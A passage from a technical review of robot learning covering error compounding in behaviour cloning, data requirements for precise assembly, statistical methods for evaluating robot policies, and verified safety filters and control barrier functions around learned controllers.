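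A simplified version of one of their examples shows why. Suppose a robot has drifted a distance *x* from its line. At the next step the distance will be either 1.1*x* + *u* or −1.1*x* + *u*, where *u* is the robot's correction. The demonstrator never left the line, so the recordings fit both formulas. Suppose also that the policy corrects in proportion to the drift, so *u* = *kx*. With *k* = −1.1, the drift vanishes under the first formula but more than doubles at every step under the second. With *k* = 0, it grows by 10% a step under both. With any other *k*, it grows faster than that under one of the two. Whatever the value of *k*, a drift of 1 mm can therefore reach at least 117 mm after 50 steps, even if the policy copied its demonstrations perfectly.

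The main theorem is more surprising because it applies to stable systems, in which disturbances die away by themselves. Even there, the error over *T* steps can grow at least as fast as 1.05^*T*, or about 130-fold over 100 steps, until it reaches a ceiling. The theorem assumes that the learner sees only demonstrations and does not know the physics. It covers policies that change smoothly with the situation, react only to the current moment, and are either deterministic or add the same kind of random noise everywhere. If the system is unstable without control, the error can grow by a factor of 2^*T*, which passes a million after 20 steps, and no method of learning from ordinary demonstrations avoids this.

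The three researchers built these worst cases to be hard, and a robot that folds boxes all day shows that many tasks are easier. But their simulation of the stable example should worry anyone who judges a policy by its prediction error. As training continued, the cloned policy's error on held-out demonstrations fell while its error in use rose. Random commands did better than any of the learned policies, because the system settled down even without sensible control.

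An engineer who knows the physics can remove the difficulty by restricting the search to policies that keep the system stable. A wide enough spread of demonstrations around the ideal path also removes it, so both sides of the Atlanta debate can find support here.

### Chunks and deliberate disturbances

In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer et al., 2025), two of the same researchers and their colleagues studied remedies that roboticists already use. The first is action chunking, in which the robot predicts a sequence of actions and carries out several before looking again. The paper proves that if the system is stable without feedback, and the policy would be stable in the physics it has implicitly learned, long enough chunks keep the error in use within a constant multiple of the error on demonstrations, however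 long the task.

A robot can make fewer mistakes by looking less often, carrying out a sequence of actions, called a chunk, before it looks again. Each look is a chance to make a wrong correction, and in a stable system earlier errors fade while the robot carries out its chunk. Short chunks are usually enough. In a simulated task of hanging up a tool, carrying out slightly longer chunks greatly improved success, but predicting a long sequence and using only its first action did not. On a simulated running robot, which is unstable without feedback, chunking was disastrous.

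A robot arm usually meets the stability condition because it has a fast, conventionally engineered controller. The learned policy outputs a target position for the gripper, and the controller drives the joints towards it and damps out disturbances. The mathematical guarantee for the policy therefore depends on a component that was not learned.

For systems that are unstable without feedback, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding small random pushes to the executed motion in about half the demonstrations, while recording the action the demonstrator intended. The recordings then show how to recover from small errors, which Ye and colleagues noted is missing from most datasets. If the demonstrator can stabilise the system and both the physics and the policies are smooth, the error in use grows at most in proportion to *T*. In simulation the method did about as well as DAgger, without running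 an unfinished policy.

Recording the disturbed actions instead of the intended ones ruined the policy, and using only disturbed demonstrations can leave a permanent drift. The smoothness condition fits manipulation poorly, because forces change abruptly when a finger touches a cup. Zhang and colleagues caution that random pushes may be unsuitable for very dexterous work, where a push could spoil the demonstration.

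### The cost of precision

Contact is also where small errors matter most, and researchers at Tsinghua University have measured how much data different levels of precision require. In *The Curse of Precision*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained more than 100 versions of Diffusion Policy in a simulator. In their main task, a robot arm put a square peg into a square hole, with a clearance that they varied from 10 mm to 4 mm. The other two tasks were stacking slender blocks and rolling a ball into a target area.

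At a fixed clearance, failures fell as a power law in the number of demonstrations, as they had with varied environments in the earlier Tsinghua study. But extra demonstrations helped much less as the fit tightened, with each doubling removing about 39% of failures at 10 mm of clearance and only 12% at 4 mm.

Xu and colleagues then asked how many demonstrations, *N*, a robot needs to reach a given success rate at clearance *P*. Their answer is log *N* = *m*/(*P* − *c*) + *n*, where *m* and *n* are fitted constants and *c* is a limit that the system cannot pass with any amount of data. For the peg, *c* was 2.35 mm. The constants match their separate fits for each clearance only if the logarithm is to base 2, and on that reading the formula gives these numbers:

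| Clearance | Demonstrations for 50% success | Demonstrations for 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 430 | 2,300 |
| 7 mm | 710 | 12,000 |
| 6 mm | 1,000 | 39,000 |
| 5 mm | 1,900 | 305,000 |
| 4 mm | 7,300 | 28 million |

The training sets they describe run from about 200 to 2,000 demonstrations, so most of the right-hand column is extrapolation, and the figure of 28 million is too unreliable to plan around. The lower rows still show why collecting more of the same recordings is a poor way to learn fine assembly, where tolerances are often below a millimetre.

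Changes to the system worked better. Removing the camera on the robot's wrist raised the limit *c* from 2.35 mm to 3.85 mm. Varying only the objects' positions, and not their sizes and angles, lowered it to 1.00 mm. That gain came from narrowing the range of variation, so a developer who wants one policy for many workshops may have to give up some precision.

The demonstrator's style also mattered. The original demonstrator was a cautious program that paused to realign the peg at the hole and succeeded about 98% of the time at 5 mm. A bolder program pushed the peg straight in and succeeded only about half the time, but the researchers kept only its successes, and the limit fell to 1.27 mm. They suggest that the cautious program's extra manoeuvres paired similar images with different actions, which confused the policy. This need not conflict with the advice to record recoveries, because Zhang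 and colleagues' proof assumes that the demonstrator's action depends only on the current situation, so the same view always leads to the same action.

The study is limited to simulation and to behaviour cloning from scratch, with one training run per data point. DYNA-2 improved on high-precision manufacturing tasks through more pretraining alone, which suggests that broad data may also move the limit. Nobody has yet measured *c* for a pretrained model. Until somebody does, the law is good evidence against relying on more task demonstrations, but weaker evidence against relying on data in general.

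### Garg's hybrid

In Atlanta, Animesh Garg of Georgia Tech made the case for data. He said it had given a common foundation to robotics, which had long been a collection of communities with separate methods. He also argued that for complex tasks, a period of empirical work has to come before the science, because engineers who insist on a model first get stuck in "analysis paralysis".

According to MIT CSAIL, Garg nevertheless says a hybrid is perhaps the best path, with data supplying the scale and models supplying constraints. His example is robots that handle objects together with a partner. Those that learned only from raw data struggled with unusual cases that a physics model could have anticipated. MIT CSAIL gives no figures for this, so the example illustrates the case for a hybrid but does not test it.

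In practice, the two approaches already overlap. As an audience member in Atlanta hinted, synthetic data comes from a simulator, and a simulator is a physical model. A learned policy also depends on a hand-designed controller to move the arm through its chunks of actions. Park accepts that learning is here to stay, but argues that once engineers have built in all the physical knowledge a robot needs, the result is no longer a foundation model, meaning one large network that learns general skills from broad data. Tedrake, by contrast, is willing to discard familiar models if the new methods require it, and hopes that studying what the networks have learned will later yield simpler ones.

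## The case for stricter testing

Both sides of the Atlanta debate point to robots that worked. Their evidence is usually a success rate over 10 to 60 attempts, and some roboticists think such numbers are too noisy and too carelessly gathered to settle the argument. Nobody can work out from a new network's design whether it will make a robot better at folding towels, so researchers have to run the robot to find out. If they cannot tell a real improvement from luck, they will keep adopting methods that do nothing, whichever side they favour.

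Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues at Cornell University and Toyota Research Institute propose rules for testing robots properly in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024). They object that papers commonly report a success rate with little or no information about the number of runs, the starting conditions or what counted as success.

### The protocol

The rules begin with a written definition of success. Three of the researchers watched a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink, hesitate above the table, put the cup down and tip it over. Two called the attempt a failure and the third called it a success. To prevent such disagreements, they would specify that the robot must pour out all the ice and put the cup back on the table without tipping it over. The person who designed the task should write the definition and somebody else should do the scoring, because an outsider is more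 likely to notice gaps in the wording.

Automatic scoring needs the same care. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026), an audit of simulated benchmarks, describes a bottle-shaking task whose checker passes a robot that lifts the bottle 3 cm off the table without shaking it.

The policies being compared should also start from the same positions. The evaluator can match the starting conditions with an image overlay, as in the EgoScale tests. In a shirt-folding test, two policies succeeded in 72% and 80% of runs. Both always succeeded from three of the five starting positions and mostly failed from a fourth. If one policy had happened to get mostly easy starts and the other mostly hard ones, the researchers might have announced a clear winner.

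Evaluators should run the policies in mixed order within one session, without knowing which is which. The evaluators' hopes and changes in sunlight then affect every policy about equally. Kress-Gazit and colleagues also keep the people who recorded the demonstrations away from the scoring, since they know how to arrange a scene to suit the robot.

These precautions caught a problem that the researchers could easily have missed. One of the shirt-folding policies had succeeded in 13 of 20 runs from four starting positions. After a reorganisation of the laboratory, the researchers ran it twice more from each position, and it failed all eight times. They suspected a distribution shift but did not trace it to a particular change in the room. If a team had tested its new policy before the reorganisation and its old one afterwards, it would have credited the new policy with a large improvement.

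In the last part of the protocol, the evaluator records how the policy fails by answering yes-or-no questions about the steps of the task during each run. In a pancake test, one policy picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake in all 23 runs, but got it onto the plate in only 4 because it had trouble lifting the pancake afterwards. A developer who saw only the 17% success rate might have discarded a policy that could already do more than half the job.

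### How much ten trials can show

A policy's true success rate is the rate it would achieve over endless attempts under the same conditions. A confidence interval is a range of true rates that fit the observed result. The ends of a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval are the lowest and highest true rates at which a result at least as extreme as the observed one would have at least a 2.5% chance of occurring.

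Suppose a robot succeeds in nine of ten attempts, and call the true rate *p*. At the lower end of the interval, nine or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, so 10*p*⁹(1 − *p*) + *p*¹⁰ = 0.025, which gives *p* = 55.5%. At the upper end, nine or fewer successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, so 1 − *p*¹⁰ = 0.025 and *p* = 99.7%. The robot might fail nearly half the time, or once in 400 attempts. More trials at the same observed rate narrow the range:

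| Result | 95% interval for the true rate | Width in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 55.5% to 99.7% | 44 |
| 45 of 50 | 78.2% to 96.7% | 18 |
| 90 of 100 | 82.4% to 95.1% | 13 |
| 450 of 500 | 87.0% to 92.5% | 5 |

Halving the width of a 95% confidence interval takes about four times as many trials. For success rates between 25% and 75% and at least 36 trials, the interval is roughly the observed rate plus or minus 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of trials. With a hundred trials, the margin is therefore about ten percentage points either way.

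The AgiBot team's tests of GE-Act 2.0 show why the number of trials behind a success rate matters. GE-Act 2.0 succeeded in 44.1% of 1,000 rollouts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 41% to 47%. But the team ran each of the 100 tasks only ten times, and for a task with four successes the interval runs from 12% to 74%.

Comparing two policies is harder, because both scores are uncertain. Suppose one succeeds in 9 of 10 attempts and another in 6 of 10. If the policies were equally good and the 15 successes fell at random among the 20 runs, a split at least this uneven would occur about 30% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test. Researchers usually want this probability, called the p-value, to be below 5% before they call a difference significant. With the same success rates, it would be about 6% for 20 runs per policy and about 1.5% for 30.

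Detecting a large difference takes far fewer runs. The shirt-folding policy succeeded in 13 of 20 runs before the reorganisation and 0 of 8 after it. The same test gives a probability of about 0.25%, so eight runs were enough.

Kress-Gazit and colleagues prefer a Bayesian calculation, which starts by treating every true success rate as equally likely and then updates on the results. One of the pancake policies succeeded in 15 of 18 runs and another in 11 of 17. From these results, they estimate an 11% chance that the second policy is actually better. This estimate is perhaps more useful to a developer than a verdict of "not significant", which many readers mistake for evidence that the policies are equal.

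### Toyota's blind trials

Toyota Research Institute applied these rules at scale in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). A large behaviour model is a policy trained on many tasks at once. Barreiros, Beaulieu, Kress-Gazit and colleagues asked whether a policy learns a particular job better after pretraining on about 1,700 hours of varied robot recordings than when trained on that job alone.

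For each starting scene, the evaluator ran all the policies in random order, restoring the scene between runs and not knowing which policy was in control. The team ran 50 rollouts for each combination of task, policy and condition, 1,800 in total on real robots. It made the tasks hard, aiming for success rates near 50%, where differences between policies are easiest to see. Other staff rechecked the scoring of about a quarter of the real rollouts. They disagreed with the original scorer about success in 2.3% of cases and about individual questions on the score sheet in 6.25%.

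Pretrained policies did better overall once the team had fine-tuned them for each task, but results varied more on single tasks. On five long tasks that were new to the robot, such as coring and slicing an apple, the team could establish a higher success rate for pretrained policies on only two. Measured by the share of steps completed, they had a clear advantage on four. In the breakfast-table task, a pretrained policy that learned from 15% of the demonstrations got further than one trained from scratch on all of them. Without fine-tuning, pretraining brought no consistent advantage.

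Barreiros and colleagues provide some of the most careful evidence for broad data, and the gains they found are modest compared with those the companies advertise. They detected many of these gains only because they ran more trials than is usual. Even 50 rollouts generally leave an uncertainty interval 20 to 30 percentage points wide. They warn of a "significant risk that many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise".

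Barreiros and colleagues' own study has two weaknesses. After the trials, the team found that a coding error had scaled some of the pretraining data wrongly. Repeating the real trials would have cost too much, so the team ran a smaller check in simulation, where the corrected model did about as well as the original in ordinary conditions and better under distribution shift. The team also trained each policy only once. Training involves random choices, so a second run could produce a better or worse policy, and the intervals do not account for this variation. The team therefore compared particular trained policies, and a firm claim about the methods would require several training runs of each.

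### Stopping early

An evaluator with limited time will be tempted to stop as soon as the new policy looks better. Suppose two policies each succeed half the time. If the evaluator decides in advance to run each one ten times, the new policy will finish at least four successes ahead by luck about 6% of the time. If the evaluator instead runs each one up to 50 times and stops as soon as the new policy is four successes ahead, the new policy will reach that lead about 43% of the time.

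Testing for a winner after every trial makes a false winner more likely, because each test is another chance for luck to produce one. This is true even if the evaluator recalculates the significance each time to account for the number of trials. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, simulated equally good policies and applied Barnard's test, a standard way to compare two success rates, after every trial. They found false winners more often than the 5% that the test allows when used once. Adding trials after an inconclusive result and testing again is invalid for the same reason.

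A sequential test accounts for repeated checks of the results. In one version, called STEP, the evaluator first chooses an acceptable chance of naming a false winner, say 5%, and the maximum number of trials. STEP spreads that risk evenly across the trials, so with a maximum of 50, each trial adds 0.1%. A computer calculates in advance which scores at each point would be so unlikely between equally good policies that the evaluator could stop without exceeding the risk allowed so far. The evaluator can therefore stop after a few trials if one policy has a large lead, but must continue if the lead is narrow.

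| Comparison | Success rates over all trials | Trials of each | Trials STEP needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel: less training or more | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 |
| Wiping up a spill: one policy, unfamiliar objects or familiar ones | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate: Octo or OpenVLA | 68% and 76% | 100 | undecided |
| Putting an aubergine in a basket (simulated): two versions of Octo | 40% and 56% | 500 | 131 |
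| Stacking cubes (simulated): two versions of Octo | 0% and 3% | 500 | 225 |

Other sequential tests also stopped early. STEP's advantage over them was largest in the cube task, where the next best test needed 329 trials, and this is the source of the "up to 32%" saving that Snyder and colleagues report. Octo is a VLA like OpenVLA. If the observed 76% and 68% were the true rates, even an ideal test would need about 500 trials of each for an 80% chance of confirming the difference. STEP prevents a false conclusion here, but it cannot confirm the difference without enough trials.

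### Partial credit

Scoring how far the robot got gives more information from each trial than recording only success or failure. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) introduced a sequential test called N-SCORE that accepts any bounded score, such as the share of steps completed.

The evaluator starts with an evidence total of 1. After each pair of runs, the evaluator multiplies the total by 1 + *ξ*(*r*₁ − *r*₀), where *r*₁ is the new policy's score between 0 and 1, *r*₀ is the old policy's score, and *ξ* is a number between 0 and 1. If *ξ* is 0.5, the total grows by half when only the new policy completes the task and halves when only the old one does. The evaluator declares the new policy better if the total reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the accepted 5% risk. With *ξ* at 0.5, eight pairs in a row in which only the new policy completes the task would be enough.

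The total behaves like a gambler's stake. If the new policy is no better, the game is at best fair, and the chance that the stake ever grows twentyfold is at most one in 20, however long the gambler plays. The evaluator can therefore check the total after every run without exceeding that limit. N-SCORE also adjusts *ξ* as it goes, using only earlier results, to reach a decision faster.

The researchers tried this on results from the Toyota study, which had used 2,000 rollouts in fixed batches for five simulated tasks. STEP, which uses only success or failure, would have needed 1,280, and N-SCORE with partial credit would have needed 598, a saving of 70%. For five real tasks, the study used 500 rollouts in fixed batches, where STEP would have needed 376 and N-SCORE 286. An older sequential test that also used partial credit would have needed only 260, so most of the saving came from partial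 credit.

A policy can complete more steps on average than another, and so earn more partial credit, yet finish the job less often, for example if it always flips the pancake and then drops it. Partial credit helps a developer choose what to work on next, but a restaurant would care whether the pancake reached the plate.

### Ranking several policies

Ranking 4 policies takes 6 pairwise comparisons, and ranking 15 takes 105. If each comparison carries a 5% risk of a false winner, a long ranking will almost certainly contain at least one. The traditional remedy is to divide the total risk equally among the pairs. With 15 policies and a total risk of 10%, each pair is allowed less than 0.1%, and meeting that limit takes many more trials.

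*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, October 2026) ranks policies by comparing them in pairs. When the evaluator decides one pair, the method transfers that pair's share of the allowed risk of error to the undecided pairs, which then need less evidence. It also directs new trials towards the policies where a decision is most likely. If A beats B and B beats C, it ranks A above C without further trials. When there is too little data to separate two policies, it leaves them tied.

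In a comparison of four policies on real robots, AnyRank reached a full ranking with about half the trials needed when trials were divided equally among the policies. In artificial data with a limit of 5,000 trials per policy, the saving was larger for ten policies (3,259 trials instead of 5,191) than for five (1,554 instead of 1,683).

An evaluator can also give AnyRank a guess about how the policies rank, for instance from a world model. A poor guess does not invalidate the result, and a good one reduced the trials needed for a towel-folding comparison only from 204 to 195. Badithela and colleagues also tested a shared leaderboard's ranking method, which always produces a full ranking, and found that the order of some policies changed as data accumulated.

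### What a bare success rate hides

Even a precise success rate measures only how runs end. *RoboEval* (2025) notes that two policies can have the same rate even if one moves fluently and the other erratically. Kress-Gazit and colleagues measured smoothness from changes in the gripper's speed, and found large differences between successful runs of a single policy that had to push a bowl of fruit across a table. In the smoothest run, the robot touched the bowl almost at once and finished in 4 seconds, while in the least smooth it waved back and forth above the bowl and took 15 seconds. People working beside a robot are likely to care about these differences.

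They also propose a way to measure near misses. An engineer uses a formal language called signal temporal logic to write a rule that must hold throughout the run, such as "whenever the gripper is in contact, it stays above this height". A program then calculates the smallest margin by which the robot kept the rule, which is negative if the robot broke it. Two policies might both keep clear of a person's hand in every run, one by 10 cm and the other by 2 mm, and only the margin would distinguish them.

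Unsafe contact lowers a robot's success rate only if the test counts it as a failure. When Kress-Gazit and colleagues had a robot put an energy bar on a tray, they did not count collisions with other items as failures. In the carrot test, Snyder and colleagues failed any run in which the robot hit the back wall or pressed too far into the table. The same success rate in both tests would therefore not imply the same level of safety for someone standing nearby.

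In *Eval-Actions*, Liu, Sheng and colleagues (2026) had ten experts grade recordings of real robots from 1 to 10 for task success, smoothness, visible collisions and speed. The experts agreed closely. The researchers then trained a program on the grades, and its scores correlated with the experts' at 0.81. It identified success or failure correctly in about 91% of recordings. The program is useful for sorting thousands of runs, but its error rate of about 9% makes it a weak basis for choosing between policies a few points apart. Liu and colleagues add that visible collisions are not a full safety check, since a camera can miss a crushing grip. *BOT-Scale* (2026) attaches an explanation to each quality score, but so far only for single-arm robots in simulation.

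A success rate also measures a robot's ability only if the robot acted alone. A hidden operator could steer the arm, or take over for the difficult part, and the recording would still end with a folded towel. Liu and colleagues label which of their recordings came from operators and which from policies, but say that the labels do not prove authenticity. Smooth movement doesn't show who was in control either, because the best policies and the best operators both move smoothly. A buyer is better protected if an independent evaluator attends the test, sees the command logs and counts any human intervention as a failure.

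### The cost

The obvious objection is that few laboratories have the robot and staff time for this much testing, because somebody has to reset the scene after every run. If a run and its reset take five minutes, 500 trials of each of two policies would occupy a robot and a person for 83 hours, to answer one question about one task. Toyota's decision not to repeat its own trials shows that the objection applies even to a rich laboratory.

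Many of the rules take little effort to follow. Writing down the success criteria takes an hour, and randomising the order takes almost no time. The evaluator is already there and can fill in a score sheet. Sequential tests save trials when the difference in performance is large, which is where researchers waste most of them. At five minutes each, the Toyota Research Institute's 1,800 real rollouts come to 150 hours, compared with the 545 hours of demonstrations it collected itself. A laboratory with the resources to collect the demonstrations probably has the resources for a serious test. Simulators may reduce the work further if their results carry over to real robots.

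Very large improvements are clear without statistical tests, so supporters of broad data can also argue that the improvements worth having don't need them. Ten successes out of ten against none is decisive, and so is the rise from 2% to 99% that Generalist reports, although the success criteria still matter. The argument becomes less convincing as robots improve. In a warehouse, a robot with a true success rate of 99% would make half as many mistakes as one with a rate of 98%, but an evaluator needs roughly 2,300 trials of each policy to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Bounding the rate of rare and dangerous failures takes even more evidence.

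A harder objection is that the protocol gains precision by holding conditions fixed. All of these tests assume that each trial is an independent draw from the conditions of interest, so their guarantees cover only the scenes the evaluator sampled. The shirt-folding policy could have had a narrow confidence interval in the original laboratory and still failed every time after the reorganisation. Kress-Gazit and colleagues ask researchers to state whether the test scenes resemble the training scenes or deliberately differ from them, and Toyota tested new objects and different robot stations as separate conditions. Each added condition needs its own trials, so a laboratory with a fixed budget has to choose between a precise estimate for one room and rough estimates for several.

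## The case for safeguards and proofs around the learned policy

A few hundred trials can be enough to rank two policies but are too few to rule out rare injuries. An evaluator who wants 95% confidence that a robot injures someone in fewer than one attempt in 100,000 needs about 300,000 attempts without an injury. At five minutes each, these attempts would take nearly three years of continuous running, and a software update halfway through would invalidate the result.

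Some roboticists therefore assume that a very large learned policy will sometimes command something dangerous, and they put a smaller component between it and the motors instead of trying to show that the policy is safe. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) argue in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* that a model large enough to interpret images and instructions is too large to be proven safe. But many safety rules, such as staying clear of walls, depend on only a few measurements, so a component that enforces them can be small enough for engineers to check, however large the policy is.

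### Proof for every input

Formal verification means proving that a program obeys a rule for every input in a stated region. For example, an engineer might require that a neural network never output "forward" when its distance readings show an obstacle less than 0.3 m ahead. A verifier program then searches that region for a set of readings that makes the network output "forward". If it finds one, the engineer has a specific fault to fix. If it proves that there is none, the rule holds throughout the region, including for readings the robot has never received.

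In the networks that most verifiers handle, each unit outputs either zero or a weighted sum of its inputs. Once the verifier fixes which units are on, the network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to check. But a network of 64 units has up to 2⁶⁴ on-off patterns, or about 18 billion billion. Verifiers can discard huge groups of patterns at once, though in the worst case the work still grows exponentially with the size of the network.

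The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) reports that many tools handle only shallow or moderately deep networks of this kind. Researchers have begun to extend them to transformers, the type of network inside most VLAs, but the tools cannot yet verify the networks that real robots use. Even with a faster verifier, the engineer would still have to define the region. "Less than 0.3 m ahead" is a simple range on a distance sensor, but nobody can write down the set of all camera images that contain a child's hand.

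### A separate module that engineers can verify

Corsi and colleagues' system, FEARL, avoids both difficulties by splitting the policy in two. A large controller, which can be a VLA, takes the images and the instruction and outputs a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A safety module with two layers of 32 units chooses the action based on this list and readings such as distances to obstacles. The verifier checks the module against every possible list, so the result holds however badly the controller misreads the scene.

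Training does not make the safety module obey the rules for every input. The verifier therefore identifies the part of the input space where it can certify the module's actions, and there the robot carries them out unchanged. Elsewhere, a program called a shield checks each action and replaces it if it breaks a rule. Corsi and colleagues tested this on simulated robots that had to reach a target without hitting anything or leaving the area.

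| Task and controller | Inputs certified | Success without shield | Success with shield | Violations without shield | Violations with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor, custom controller | 78.9% | 73.1% | 71.3% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Indoor, VLA | 91.2% | 80.1% | 68.2% | 2.7% | 0% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 89.6% | 87.2% | 1.6% | 0% |

Verification took between 25 and 55 minutes per task, and engineers need to do it only once before deployment. The shield lowered the success rate only slightly except with the VLA, where replacing 1.1% of actions lowered it by 12 percentage points. A safe replacement action may not advance the task, and it may leave the robot in a position that the controller handles badly.

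A real wheeled robot had no collisions in 18 runs with the shield, but collided in 27.8% of runs without it. It succeeded in 61.1% of runs either way. Eighteen collision-free runs are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 18%, so the case for safety rests mainly on the certificate.

That certificate is weaker than a full proof because the verifier relies on sampling. In the simulated tasks, Corsi and colleagues set it to give 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified region is unsafe. That percentage gives every input equal weight, but a robot encounters some inputs far more often than others. Their bound on the violation rate therefore multiplies the 0.5% by the certified share of inputs and by the highest concentration of the robot's time in any part of the input space. If that concentration were 100 times the average, the bound for the indoor task with the custom controller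 would be 0.005 × 0.789 × 100, or violations in about 39% of steps. The evidence that the robots did far better than that comes from trials, not from the certificate.

### How a control barrier function works

FEARL's robots choose among a few fixed moves. For an arm that moves continuously, engineers often use a control barrier function *h*, which measures how far the robot is from breaking a safety limit. It is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the limit. A safety filter then enforces d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*, so *h* can shrink no faster than a constant *α* times its current value.

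Suppose an arm is 0.20 m from a person's hand and must stay at least 0.05 m away. The margin *h* is 0.15 m. If *α* is 2 per second, *h* may shrink by at most 2 × 0.15 = 0.30 m per second. While the hand is still, the arm can therefore approach at no more than 0.30 m/s. The cap falls as the gap closes:

| Distance to the hand | Margin *h* | Highest approach speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 m | 0.15 m | 0.30 m/s |
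| 0.15 m | 0.10 m | 0.20 m/s |
| 0.10 m | 0.05 m | 0.10 m/s |
| 0.06 m | 0.01 m | 0.02 m/s |

If the arm always moves at the cap, its margin after *t* seconds is 0.15*e*^(−2*t*) metres. This is about 2 cm after one second and 3 mm after two, and it never reaches zero. Any slower approach leaves a larger margin. The proof holds for any policy because it depends only on the motion the filter allows.

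Many times a second, the filter sends the robot the permitted velocity closest to the policy's command. If the policy commands 0.50 m/s towards the hand and 0.10 m/s sideways, the filter reduces the speed towards the hand to 0.30 m/s and leaves the sideways speed alone. It does not change a command to approach at 0.20 m/s.

The guarantee assumes that the arm can follow the filtered command. With *α* at 2, the arm never has to brake harder than 0.6 m/s², which is gentle. With *α* at 10, it could approach at 1.5 m/s from the same distance, but it would then have to brake at 15 m/s², about one and a half times the acceleration of gravity. If the hand also moves towards the arm at 0.50 m/s, then with *α* at 2 the margin shrinks too fast even when the arm is still, so the arm has to back away at 0.20 m/s.

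### Filters on VLAs

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, December 2025) adds a barrier filter to a VLA. Its system, AEGIS, gives the instruction and a camera image to a vision-language model, which names the object most likely to be in the way, such as a red milk carton. A detector finds the object in the image, and depth cameras locate it in space. AEGIS then fits the smallest ellipsoid around it, places another around the gripper, and uses the gap between the two as *h*. The filtering step takes about a third of a millisecond.

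To test AEGIS, the researchers added obstacles to 16 LIBERO tasks and ran 1,600 episodes with the VLA π0.5. With AEGIS, the share of episodes without a collision rose from 17.1% to 68.9%. The success rate rose from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because the robot without AEGIS often knocked obstacles into positions that hid the target.

AEGIS guards only the gripper, whereas *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) guards points all over the arm and on any object it holds. It computes *h* by solving Poisson's equation over a map of the occupied space, so that *h* is zero on every obstacle's surface and positive in the free space between obstacles. Wilkinson and colleagues also retested AEGIS under their own collision criteria, supplying it with the correct name of each obstacle.

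| Method | No collision | Task success | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| AEGIS | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| VLPSA | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |

VLPSA had a third as many collisions as AEGIS, but it did not complete more tasks safely. In one group of tasks, its success rate fell to 39%, below the unfiltered policy's 49.5%. Wilkinson and colleagues saw the VLA try to pick up objects that the filter would not let it touch. The VLA also failed when it needed to plan a long route around an obstacle. Hu and colleagues saw a related problem with AEGIS, which sometimes lifted the arm higher than it had been in most of the training data. This distribution shift made the policy behave erratically.

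### What the sensors miss

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper will not hit the obstacle if the system has identified the right object and the ellipsoids fully enclose the gripper and the obstacle. The proof does not protect a person whose hand the cameras cannot see. AEGIS still had collisions in about 31% of episodes. The researchers attribute these mainly to errors in identifying, locating and measuring the obstacle, and partly to the unguarded parts of the arm.

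*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) measures how much protection a safety filter loses when its estimate of the obstacle's position is wrong. When the obstacle moved 2.5 cm after the system had located it, the filter kept 82% of its benefit, but at 5 cm it kept only 28%. Agarwal's own filter covers the gripper, wrist and forearm, and tracks the obstacle's movement in the camera image. Across six simulated conditions, most with a moving obstacle, it reduced the share of episodes in which the obstacle was disturbed from 65.6% to 27.3%. In one condition, the vision-language model named the wrong object in 6 of 624 episodes, and the filter protected that object instead.

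Better perception would not remove all the collisions. In the same condition, the robot disturbed the obstacle in 18.4% of episodes even when the filter was given the obstacle's exact shape and motion, compared with 46% for the unfiltered policy. The system updates its commands at intervals, only approximates the motion of each part of the arm, and leaves the obstacle's speed out of the barrier rule. If no permitted motion exists, it carries out the policy's original command. Agarwal therefore treats the reduction in collisions as an experimental result, not a guarantee. On a real arm, the robot touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it.

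More sensors help with blind spots. Wilkinson and colleagues used two laser scanners and two stereo cameras on a real arm. In one continuous trial, the arm put a banana in a bowl twice while a person and a ball repeatedly got in its way, and the margin stayed positive throughout. But the map still omits any obstacle that no sensor observes, and a fast obstacle will have moved by the time it appears on the map.

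*Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) presents a safety filter for robots that move around people. A filter with full information about the scene trains a second one that uses only camera images. The camera-only filter does not need an estimate of where the obstacles are, and it reduced collisions in simulation and in real tests. But it is also a learned network, so distribution shift can affect it too, and its developers have yet to make one filter that works in unfamiliar places. An alarm for unfamiliar situations could cover part of that gap.

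### Rules that depend on meaning

A robot that picks up a cup has to touch the cup but not the fingers of a child reaching for it. A safety filter cannot distinguish the cup from the fingers by distance alone. Wilkinson and colleagues remove the target object from the obstacle map so that the arm can grasp it, so what the filter protects depends on a detector's output. Corsi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot enforce a rule such as keeping a glass away from the edge of a table, because the robot would have to recognise the glass from its camera images.

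Engineers can express some of these rules as margins. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes earlier work that used barrier functions for semantic constraints, meaning rules that depend on what an object is. For a full cup, *h* could be how many degrees further it can tilt before it spills. If the limit is 20° and the cup is tilted by 5°, *h* is 15°. With *α* at 2 per second, the robot may then tilt it further at up to 30° per second. The mathematics is the same as for the hand, but the system must first recognise that the cup is full. Manganaris and colleagues note that barrier functions and similar certificates usually cover only staying within limits or settling into a target state. Many human expectations don't fit that form, which is one reason other researchers add safety costs to the policy's training.

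### When stopping is unsafe

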